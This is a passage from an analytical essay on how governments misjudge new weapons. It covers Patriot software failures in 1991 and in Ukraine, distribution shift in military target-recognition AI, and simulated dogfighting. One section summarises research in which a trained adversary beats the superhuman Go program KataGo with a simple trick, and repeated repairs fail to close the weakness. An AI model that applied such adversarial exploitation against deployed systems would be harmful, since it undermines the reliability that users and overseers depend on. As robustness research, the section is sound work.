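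Good forecasts are forgotten in the same way, including one of O'Hanlon's. Before the 2003 invasion he estimated in *Counting Casualties* that a war to overthrow Saddam Hussein would kill between about 100 and 5,000 American service members. The toll of the invasion fell inside that range. His testimony to Congress, published by Brookings as *War Against Saddam's Regime*, described the war in its title as "winnable but no cakewalk" and discussed the occupation first. A range whose top is fifty times its bottom is easy to get right, but he made it wide deliberately. In Brookings' *Overthrowing Saddam*, he had called trying to forecast the 1991 war "chastening" for anyone who thought precise predictions were possible. He noted in *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* that other analysts had become more wary of giving any estimate at all. The failures of 1991 therefore left fewer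 forecasts to check in 2003.

The bomber, the tank and the precision munition are famous partly because people misjudged them, so they suffer from the same bias. They can show how a wrong estimate arose and how long it lasted. To find out how often governments misjudge new weapons, a historian would also have to count the many rifles, radios and trucks that did what their buyers expected.

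## Software updates: Patriot against altered Russian missiles in Ukraine

A weapon that runs on software may perform differently a year after an army buys it, because its makers can change the software without changing the hardware. The American air defence system Patriot is a well-documented example from two wars 34 years apart. Engineers wrote its software's rules by hand instead of using modern machine learning to derive them from data, so the case shows how updates alone affect people's estimates.

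### Dhahran, February 1991

A Patriot battery tracks an incoming aircraft or missile by radar and fires interceptors at it. The US Army designed the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and expected each battery to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed put for days and guarded airfields, ports and cities against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which Patriot had never faced.

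GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced a fatal failure to the way one battery's computer kept time. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would be a moment later, then searched only that area of sky, called the range gate. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, so the conversion introduced a small error that grew with the count.

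After one hour the computer's time was off by 0.0034 seconds, which moved the gate 7 metres. After eight hours the gate was off by 55 metres, after 20 hours by 137 metres and after 100 hours by 687 metres. Beyond about 20 hours the Scud fell outside the gate, and the computer ignored it.

On 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

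The Army had learned of the fault two weeks earlier. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office received the Israeli data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this data. They assumed that no other crew ran its battery for eight hours, and did not calculate it. They released a correction on 16 February, and five days later warned crews that very long run times could throw off the aim, without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, because the Army needed that long to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Restarting the battery took about a minute and would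 have reset the clock.

On the day of the attack, two Patriot batteries with identical radars and launchers could differ completely in what they could stop, depending on their software version and the hours since their last restart. Neither an Iraqi observer nor Alpha Battery's crew could have seen the difference. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so even an accurate measurement of the system could soon be out of date.

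### What Russia changed

Ukraine relies on Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, which climb and then dive at several times the speed of sound. No other system in Ukrainian service can intercept the ground-launched Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile, according to the Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

An Iskander-M can swerve in flight, and Patriot's software has to predict where it will be when the interceptor arrives. In May 2025 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that Russia had improved its missiles in ways that made this prediction harder. According to The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed this in an official report covering April to June. In the report's two examples, Ukraine shot down one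 of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June but stopped seven of 13 on 9 July.

That autumn, officials told the Financial Times that the missiles now flew a normal course and then dived abruptly. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann finds this at least somewhat plausible in *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, published in Missile Matters. Russian engineers could have altered the path through the onboard computer and the mission-planning software without changing the hardware. They may have noticed that missiles on steeper paths, which leave the defender less time, got through more often, and then copied those paths.

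The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reviewed the competing explanations in *Iskander*. A steeper and faster dive would let the missile swerve harder, because the available sideways force rises with the square of its speed. But the newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander, so sharp turns should not defeat it easily. RUSI thought better decoys would explain the reports of a software upgrade at least as well. The Iskander can release small decoys, and new software could help them fool the radar in the interceptor's nose. RUSI found no concrete evidence for this beyond the reports.

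By late 2025, Russia had fired more than 900 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine. Observers could agree that Patriot was doing worse, but specialists with access to years of strike data still could not tell which part of the missile had changed, so they could not say how long the decline would last. The aircraft carrier's value, by contrast, became plain to every navy after Midway.

### What the interception rate measures

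The Financial Times, citing Ukrainian Air Force data, reported that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, according to The Independent's *Russia ‘using deadly new missile upgrade’ to bypass Ukraine’s Patriot air defence* (2025). Other counts differ. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war, put the August rate at 44%. RUSI gives 37% for June to September as a whole, when Ukraine shot down 67 of 179 missiles. All of these sources show a sharp fall in the autumn.

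The 6% rate is based on very few missiles. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, more than three times as many as in September, which implies roughly 30 in September. Six per cent of 30 is about two, so the rate would have doubled if Ukraine had shot down two more.

A single night can also determine the monthly interception rate, so a month without a night of many interceptions looks like a collapse in performance. Ukraine usually stops either most of the missiles in an attack or none. RUSI found that in 273 of 345 attacks since September 2022, Ukraine intercepted no Iskander or Kinzhal. In the summer of 2025, six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions, and in one of them Ukraine shot down 17 of 27 missiles.

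These figures also do not measure Patriot alone, because they count every ballistic missile fired at Ukraine, including those aimed at places no Patriot could reach. Ukraine had six to eight batteries, depending on the count, and could protect only a few cities. Suppose Patriot stops 60% of the missiles it can engage. If Russia aims 60% of its missiles at defended places, Ukraine intercepts 36% overall. If Russia aims only 10% at them the next month, the overall rate falls to 6%, even though neither side's weapons have changed. Hoffmann notes that Russia was firing more ballistic missiles at targets near the front, where Ukraine seldom deploys Patriots. Settling the matter would require the number of interceptions Ukraine attempted, which it does not publish.

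Changed targets cannot fully explain the decline, because RUSI found that the interception rate also fell in places where a Patriot launcher was known to be present, such as Kyiv and Odesa. But it had already dropped to 15% during 2024, well before officials spoke of altered missiles.

A shortage of interceptors is another possible explanation for the drop. When Ukraine first received Patriots, it often fired two or three interceptors at each target, and by 2025 it probably fired one. Hoffmann cites a reported success rate of 60% to 70% for a single PAC-3 before the drop. At 65%, and if each shot succeeds or fails independently, two interceptors stop 88% of missiles and one stops 65%. Hoffmann concedes that the shortage probably doesn't explain the fall between August and September, because it already existed in August. Large salvos are a weaker explanation, because RUSI found that Ukraine,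 if anything, did better against bigger groups of Iskanders.

Russia probably made its missiles harder to hit, since American and Ukrainian officials both confirmed it. But they described the change in the spring, and Ukraine had its best months of the year for intercepting missiles that summer, so the software change alone does not account for the September figure.

### What followed

In November 2025 Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, said that the American manufacturers Raytheon and Lockheed Martin were working with Ukraine to help Patriot cope with the altered missiles (Roaten, *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*). Combat in Ukraine had already informed earlier revisions of Patriot's software, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

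The rate recovered, fell again, recovered, and then almost vanished:

| Period | Ballistic missiles stopped | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 37% or 44% | Officials had described altered missiles since May |
| September 2025 | 6% | Russia fired only about 30 |
| October 2025 | Under 20% | Russia fired 108 |
| December 2025 | About 25% | Manufacturers were working on an update |
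| January 2026 | Nearly 40% | Ukraine may have received new interceptors |
| April 2026 | 17% | The Iran war had used up interceptors |
| June 2026 | 41% | The rate fell to zero in an attack on 6 July |
| September to November 2026 | About 8% | Launchers stood empty as shipments waited |

The December figure comes from Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation suggested that a delivery of PAC-3s might have contributed to the January recovery, and in April it linked the new fall to the interceptors used in the Iran war. The June figure is from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII*, which also records a drop from 44% on 15 June to 17% on 2 July and zero on 6 July, and attributes it to depleted stocks. The last row combines 26 known interceptions with an outside estimate of 331 launches, because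 the Air Force did not publish the total, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

The interception rate rose and fell with deliveries of interceptors. If altered software had been the main cause throughout, the rate should have stayed low until the manufacturers fixed Patriot, then stayed high until Russia made another change. The manufacturers' update may have helped in January, but no public figure separates its effect from that of the newly delivered interceptors. By October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky was saying that Ukraine received about 150 Patriot interceptors a year from the United States and needed to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*).

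A government that judged Patriot by an interception rate of 6% or 8% would badly overrate its own missiles against an American battery with full launchers. Observers of the war in Ukraine could conclude that Patriot is obsolete when its launchers are empty, just as observers of the Iraq war credited superb weapons for success that came from weak opposition.

### Shorter cycles

Russia adapted faster to guided shells. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the rate was 6%. He estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine performs at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

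Small drones go through a similar cycle. A pilot steers by radio, the enemy jams the frequencies in use, the maker switches to others, and the enemy jams those too. Some makers avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, but that takes new hardware. Other adaptations are slower. Kyiv Dialogue found that Russia keeps the same size and mix for its large air raids for one or two quarters at a time.

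Rapid countermeasures predate software. In 1940 the British jammed the radio beams that guided German bombers at night, and the Germans switched to a different system within months. Software allows faster changes, which don't show up in photographs.

The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial AI models at a similar speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls the Department of Defense, told its chief AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It also called for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove.

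Three months later, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight weeks after Google's commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The delay was nearly twice the target but short by earlier standards. Microsoft had needed 18 months to offer GPT-4 on its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The two cases aren't quite alike, because the newer platform handles sensitive but unclassified work.

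Older procedures may stop the Pentagon from regularly meeting its target. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that all three services routinely need three to six months or more to authorise software for their networks. According to ExecutiveGov, a Pentagon official has said that authorisation can take up to two years, long enough for a model to be out of date before anyone uses it.

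Most people on the platform use it to draft documents and sort data, so a new model there does not change how a missile flies. The target matters more for the memorandum's plan to use AI agents in battle management, from campaign planning to attacks. It also matters more for systems such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, which developers also revise while it is in use.

### How an estimate goes stale

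Suppose an intelligence agency needs 26 weeks to assess a rival's system, and the rival updates that system every six weeks. When the assessment arrives, it describes a version about four updates old. If leaders rely on it for another 26 weeks, until the next one is ready, it will be eight or nine updates old. Even an assessment that took only 13 weeks would be about two updates old when it arrived.

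The owner has the same problem. If clearing a model took Courtney's three to six months and the developer released a new one every six weeks, a model would be two to four releases old by the time the armed services cleared it. They could skip some checks to catch up, but they would know less about what they were fielding.

The error from missing updates depends on whether they all move a system's success rate in the same direction. If each update raises or lowers the rate by five percentage points at random, an estimate that misses four updates will be off by about 10 points, because some of the changes cancel out. If all four move the rate in the same direction, as may happen when the enemy keeps adapting and the owner does not respond, the estimate will be off by 20 points.

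Governments also learn of their own improvements at once but of their rivals' much later, partly because they hide changes that an enemy could counter. Each therefore compares its own newest version with its rival's old one. Suppose the two states in the bargaining model are evenly matched, and each has just made four improvements that the other hasn't seen. If every improvement adds five percentage points to a state's chance of winning, A puts its own chance at 70%, while B, reasoning the same way, puts A's chance at 30%. That 40-point gap exceeds the 30-point limit, so they cannot settle, even though A's true chance is still 50% because the improvements cancel out.

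This is mutual optimism, and neither side needs to be vain to fall into it. Leaders can avoid it by assuming that the rival has been updating too, the kind of inference Fey and Ramsay expect of rational governments. Five points in the odds of winning a war is also a lot for one software update. Ukraine's interception rate swung by 30 points or more without deciding the war. If each update moved the odds by only two points, A would put its chances at 58% and B would put A's chances at 42%, and that 16-point gap would leave plenty of room for a deal.

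Updates can also reduce the harm from an unexpected weapon failure, because the owner can repair the weapon instead of replacing it. RUSI attributes part of the marked improvement in missile defence over the past 30 years to the work that followed Patriot's poor performance in 1991. An aggressor who plans to win through a flaw in the enemy's software therefore has to win before the enemy fixes it. That should discourage plans for long wars more than short ones. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and an army that updated its systems every six weeks would have had one chance to fix anything. In the Dhahran case, engineers wrote the correction within five days of seeing the data, but it still arrived too late.

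### Using an advantage before it expires

In *A Matter of Time* (2018), the political scientist Max Smeets described cyberweapons as transitory. A program that breaks into a computer through a flaw works only until someone closes the flaw, and using it makes the flaw more likely to be found. A government with such a weapon may feel pressure to use it while it still works. The same reasoning applies to a missile with a new flight path that the enemy's software cannot yet follow.

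Using the weapon also spends it, which is a reason to wait. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev weighed the two risks in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). In a simplified version of their model, let *V* be the value of still having a working weapon next month, *P* the chance that it survives the month unused, and *S* the chance that it survives being used. Using it now is worthwhile only if the immediate gain exceeds

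(*P* − *S*) × *V*.

Say *V* is 100 and the weapon has a 20% chance of surviving use. If *P*, its chance of surviving unused, is 90%, its owner should hold it back for any gain below 70. If the rival updates so often that *P* is only 30%, any gain above 10 is enough. Frequent patching therefore means a smaller gain can justify using a weapon, even if nobody has found the flaw, because any routine update might close it by accident.

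Many flaws last much longer than this suggests. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that more than 200 secret software exploits survived for an average of almost seven years. A government that expects to find new flaws as old ones close also loses little by giving one up.

The bargaining model raises a larger objection. By Powell's condition, an expiring advantage would lead the same two states to war only if it were worth more than 30 percentage points. An altered flight path that shifts the odds of winning by ten points falls well short of that. Even if the rival did not know about the advantage, so that one side put its chance of winning at 60% and the other put it at 50%, the two could still reach a settlement. To go to war over one unpatched flaw, a government would have to believe that the flaw could decide the whole war.

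That restraint is much weaker once a war has begun, or where an attack risks little, as with many cyber operations. Russia fired more than three times as many ballistic missiles in October 2025 as in September, the month when Ukraine's interception rate collapsed. The increase is consistent with a commander using an advantage before the manufacturers could remove it, but Russia might have fired more missiles anyway as winter approached and Ukraine's power stations became more valuable targets.

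## Systems their own users misjudge: target recognition that failed outside its training data

Engineers traced the Patriot failure at Dhahran to a single rounding error, and anyone with the Israeli data could have calculated when a battery would stop engaging Scuds. Nobody can do that calculation for a system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, so it can behave in ways its owner doesn't expect even if no one has updated it.

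To build a program that recognises tanks, developers collect photographs, label each with the vehicle it shows, and let a computer adjust millions of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. The weights may come to reflect the shape of the turret, or the dusty ground on which most of the tanks were standing, and developers cannot easily tell which by inspecting the weights. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can check rule-based software by working through the ways its rules might fail. But a program that classifies images could receive an almost unlimited variety of pictures, so testers have to run it on a sample and assume it will perform similarly on the rest.

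That assumption is safe only while the pictures in use resemble the sample. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions it meets in use, such as a new climate, a different camera angle or a layer of camouflage. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a civilian example. Models that had successfully predicted shopping trends and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The paper notes that operators can sometimes see a system getting worse, but not always. A pilot in 1991 who lost sight of his target behind cloud knew it, but a recognition program will often label an unfamiliar picture just as it would a familiar one.

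The name usually comes with a confidence score. A program is *calibrated* if its scores match its results, so that nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are right. Researchers measure the mismatch by grouping the answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. An inaccurate program can still be well calibrated. If it is right 25% of the time and its scores are around 25%, its users know to check every answer.

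### The Air Force experiment

An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets did well in ideal conditions. At first it received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service, said in 2021 that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90%. The news site Defense One reported his remarks under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

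The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, and the 25% was its accuracy after the change. The 65-point gap therefore measures how overconfident the program was. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the ideal conditions, so these numbers don't show how much accuracy the program lost.

The public record of the experiment is a few sentences from one official, Simpson, who did not name the program or say how many images it was tested on or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which of them caused the failure. Later retellings add no information and sometimes distort his account. A 2026 article in Air Force Times gives 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions," although the figure came from a test. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it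 does.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One quoted, said that programs become brittle when they learn from too many images of one type or from one angle. An air force may have a huge stock of overhead images but very few from other angles. It cannot easily photograph more Russian or Chinese missile launchers, whereas a company developing driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians.

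### Maven in deserts, jungle and snow

The best-known accuracy figures for a system in service are Bloomberg's 2024 figures for Maven. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Air Force Times reports that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

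The journalist Katrina Manson found a similar pattern for her book *Project Maven*. According to The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A soldier would still recognize a tank without its turret, but few of the training images would have shown one.

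The meaning of "60%" is unclear, because it could be the share of real vehicles that a program finds or the share of its detections that are real, and the two can differ enormously. The review reports that Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after its arrival in Ukraine. Suppose that 100 square kilometres contain 50 vehicles and the software finds 30 of them, or 60%. At that rate of false detections, it also marks 1,000 things that are not vehicles, so only about 3% of its marks are correct. Analysts can still use such a system if they check each mark, which is tedious, but a drone that attacked every mark would waste nearly all its ammunition.

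These figures are out of date. Maven's developers went through more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for Ukraine. Most of the more recent public tests come from outside the programme.

### Newer systems, same problem, smaller gaps

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch organisation that does much of the country's defence research, have run several of these tests. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a program on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how well it locates vehicles and names their types, the program scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

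They then tried to fix it without training it on any real camouflage. In one version, they drew black bars across some of the training photographs. In another, they used an image-editing model that anyone can download to add artificial camouflage.

| Training photographs | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
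| With black bars added | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With artificial camouflage added | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

The artificial camouflage recovered about 13 of the 30 lost points overall. It helped most with foliage and may have slightly hurt with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat heat and other sensors as well as the eye. On uncamouflaged vehicles, all three versions scored within about a point of one another, so an owner who tested only on those could not have told the best from the worst. Most photographs were close-ups from the ground, which made the vehicles easy to see. They would probably be harder to recognize from a drone.

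In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), another TNO group, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, simulated snow by covering photographs with small grey dots, from none of the picture to all of it. Tuning an off-the-shelf model on 16 example photographs of each vehicle type raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. But the group's robustness figures imply that the model's average accuracy across all amounts of snow barely moved, from about 30% to 32%. A much larger off-the-shelf model, with no tuning, scored 88.5% on clear photographs and averaged about 63% in the snow.

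A buyer comparing clear-weather scores would have thought the two products were equal, though one was twice as good in snow. Tuning had raised the advertised score by 32 points but barely improved the program in the conditions where an army might need it. The group used dots in place of real snow and ran each test only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Larger models lost less of their accuracy in these tests, which is encouraging for the newest systems but helps less on small drones, which have little room for computing hardware.

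Footage from the war in Ukraine gives a rougher test. Alblas and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf model on vehicles from three public videos, and it was right 81% of the time on one, 88% on another and 45% on the third. Accuracy varied with video quality. The videos contained only 289 images in total, but someone who had tested the model only on the two easier ones would have expected nearly twice the accuracy it had on the hard one. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, the US Army's academy, takes the stricter view that algorithms are reliable only where conditions match their training. That now seems a little too strict, since a general-purpose model with no special training got more than 80% on two combat videos.

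Confidence scores have been more reliable elsewhere than in the 2021 experiment. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for an off-the-shelf model that named 74% of images correctly across a range of civilian collections, with an average gap of 4.4 points between confidence and accuracy. On satellite photographs, the model was right 64% of the time and the gap was about 9 points. The gap in the Air Force program was 65 points. However, nobody had tried to disguise anything in the civilian photographs.

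Software that proposes plans raises the same difficulty. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, an algorithm produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Some of the plans were unworkable, including one type that called for infrared-guided weapons in the wrong weather. Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The users could recognise a bad plan because they knew how to plan an attack themselves, but they might not recognise one in a kind of war that none of them had fought.

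### Programs that beat champions and lose to a trick

Better training data helps with snow and jungle, which, unlike an enemy, do not change in response to the software. Research on the board game Go shows that an opponent who looks for a weakness can do serious damage even to a system whose average skill is far beyond any human's.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. KataGo, the strongest program whose code is public, learned mainly by playing against itself. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program's odd strategy is to build a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surround KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not. The attacking program wins more than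 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Yet Wang, a novice, beat the attacking program himself, as he and his colleagues describe in *Human games*. No single rating of strength fits these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats champions, and a novice beats the attacker. A government that ranks its own and its rival's AI by average performance assumes that such a rating exists.

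The Go program KataGo was clearly strong on average. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he started with a two-stone advantage, according to Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

Repairing the weakness proved hard, even though people can explain it to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

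- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after more training, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defence.
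- They built a new program on a different type of neural network, and the same trick beat it.

KataGo did improve against the attackers it had already met, losing only a few per cent of games to them after the nine rounds. Letting it consider more positions before each move also helped, although the best attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo considered more than 65,000 per move. An armed force that repaired its software after each failure in the field might likewise find that the software worked well against tactics it had already met but poorly against new ones.

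The attackers could play against an exact copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas few enemies get such access to a missile's software. But the trick also worked on other Go programs, so practising on a similar public system may be enough. And if an armed force fields commercial models soon after their release, as the Pentagon intends to, its enemies may be able to test the same models.

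### Hype, distrust and accurate expectations

Failures caused by snow or clever opponents affect the likelihood of war only through what leaders believe about their systems. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* models how those beliefs change. It compares how effective people think a technology is with how effective it really is, across three periods of the technology's life.

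In the *automation bias* period, people expect more of the technology than it can deliver, and users who think the machine is nearly infallible stop looking for its mistakes. Disappointments and accidents then lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, which produces a *trust gap*, when people underrate it. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With experience, expectations come to match performance. Horowitz calls this the *calibrated* period, applying the term to users in the same sense as to a program.

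He presents the model as a simplification, since some products, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype, and an accident can push users back into distrust. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it, so a military might shorten the dangerous period by training its staff.

Maven's history fits the model only loosely. Pentagon officials were enthusiastic from the beginning, but the first people to use the software in the field distrusted it immediately. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from Manson's book that special operators in Somalia found it useless in 2017 and disconnected it. Their distrust was justified, since more than half of its detections were wrong. Use grew as the software improved, and after 2022 it spread through the whole US military. People in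 the same armed forces were therefore in different periods of the model at the same time. That is worrying if the people who decide on war are enthusiasts and the people who have seen the system fail are several ranks below them.

Users' calibration may not last. An analyst who had learned in Afghanistan to expect 70% accuracy from Maven's models would have been well calibrated there but badly overconfident when using the same software in the Philippines. Software updates can have a similar effect. Users of military AI might therefore go through the initial period of misjudgment repeatedly, whereas users of rifles went through it once.

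### Which mistakes lead towards war

Horowitz considers the automation bias period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because leaders may rely too much on algorithms that warn of an attack, or overrate their surveillance and take chances in a crisis. He thinks the main danger in the trust gap is that officers ignore good software that would have exposed a false alarm. He allows that a little distrust could guard against trusting a warning too much.

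The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how large the first mistake would have to be to cause a conventional war. Suppose a government believes its recognition software adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning because the software scored 88% in tests, but the war takes place in snow, where accuracy is 32%. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to accuracy, the software adds only about 7 points, and the government has overestimated its chance of winning by about 13. This error alone is well within the earlier example's 30-point limit and would not prevent a settlement, but it would if robots had cut the cost of war to 5 a side, which lowers the limit to 10 points.

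Distrust makes a government more cautious only when it distrusts its own weapons. Suppose two states are evenly matched and their software is equally good. If both governments trust both systems, or dismiss both, they still agree that the odds are even. But if each trusts its own software and dismisses its rival's, both become overconfident, just as they do when neither has seen the other's updates. A government might easily believe both things, because it has seen its own system's test scores but knows of its rival's failures only from news reports, if at all.

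People who know they can't predict what their system will do may hold back. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives against targets that aren't hidden, and his company leaves the decision to strike to a human operator. But he is being cautious about one tool in a war that began without it. A leader who distrusts targeting software can still attack with artillery. Doubt about AI should deter a leader from going to war only when the plan for victory depends on AI.

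Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that leaders who cannot tell how much AI weapons matter may also overestimate them for fear of investing too little. Such leaders may even seek a conflict in which to test the weapons. The paper offers no case of a government starting a war for that reason, and a war would be an expensive test. It seems more plausible that a government already inclined to intervene would count the chance to test its weapons as a benefit.

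CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a more plausible way for lost confidence to cause escalation. A government that discovers in a crisis that someone has tampered with its AI may stop trusting the software and doubt that its forces would work or survive if it waited. If war already seems close, that doubt is a reason to strike first.

The overconfident attacker is still the clearest risk, though his confidence can be reasonable at first. He chooses the place and the season, so he can pick conditions that resemble his training data, such as open ground in summer, and his test scores may then predict the software's performance quite accurately on the first day. His mistake would be to expect them to stay accurate, because the defender can change what the software sees, sometimes by simple means. Foliage alone cut the TNO program's score from 87 to 54.

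## Testing by simulation: the X-62A dogfighting aircraft

An armed force with too few real examples of an enemy's weapons can train a program in a simulator instead. Developers then judge the program largely by its performance there, so they can trust the weapon only as far as they trust the simulator. The US military's effort to teach software to fly a fighter shows where simulation and reality differ, because it began with a computer contest in 2020 and moved to real aircraft within three years.

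### Five to nil

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built software agents, programs that choose their own actions, to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range duel between fighters. The winning agent, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors and flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the laboratory that built the simulator, reports that the pilot survived the first passes only in the last fight.

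They also concede that the agents had "perfect state information." *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin agent that also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. Fifty times a second, the simulator gave this agent its opponent's position, speed and orientation with no sensor error. The pilot's headset displayed similar information, but he had to read it and react. In a real dogfight, neither side gets such data, and pilots can lose sight of each other.

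The gun was also unrealistic, because it fired no bullets. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

An agent therefore did twice as much damage per second at 1,000 feet as at 2,000. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot must aim where the target will be. Attacking head-on at such short range also risks a collision that would kill both crews. Heron's agent owed much of its success to accurate head-on gun attacks.

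Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with many caveats. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he said.

### How an agent learns from a simulator's mistakes

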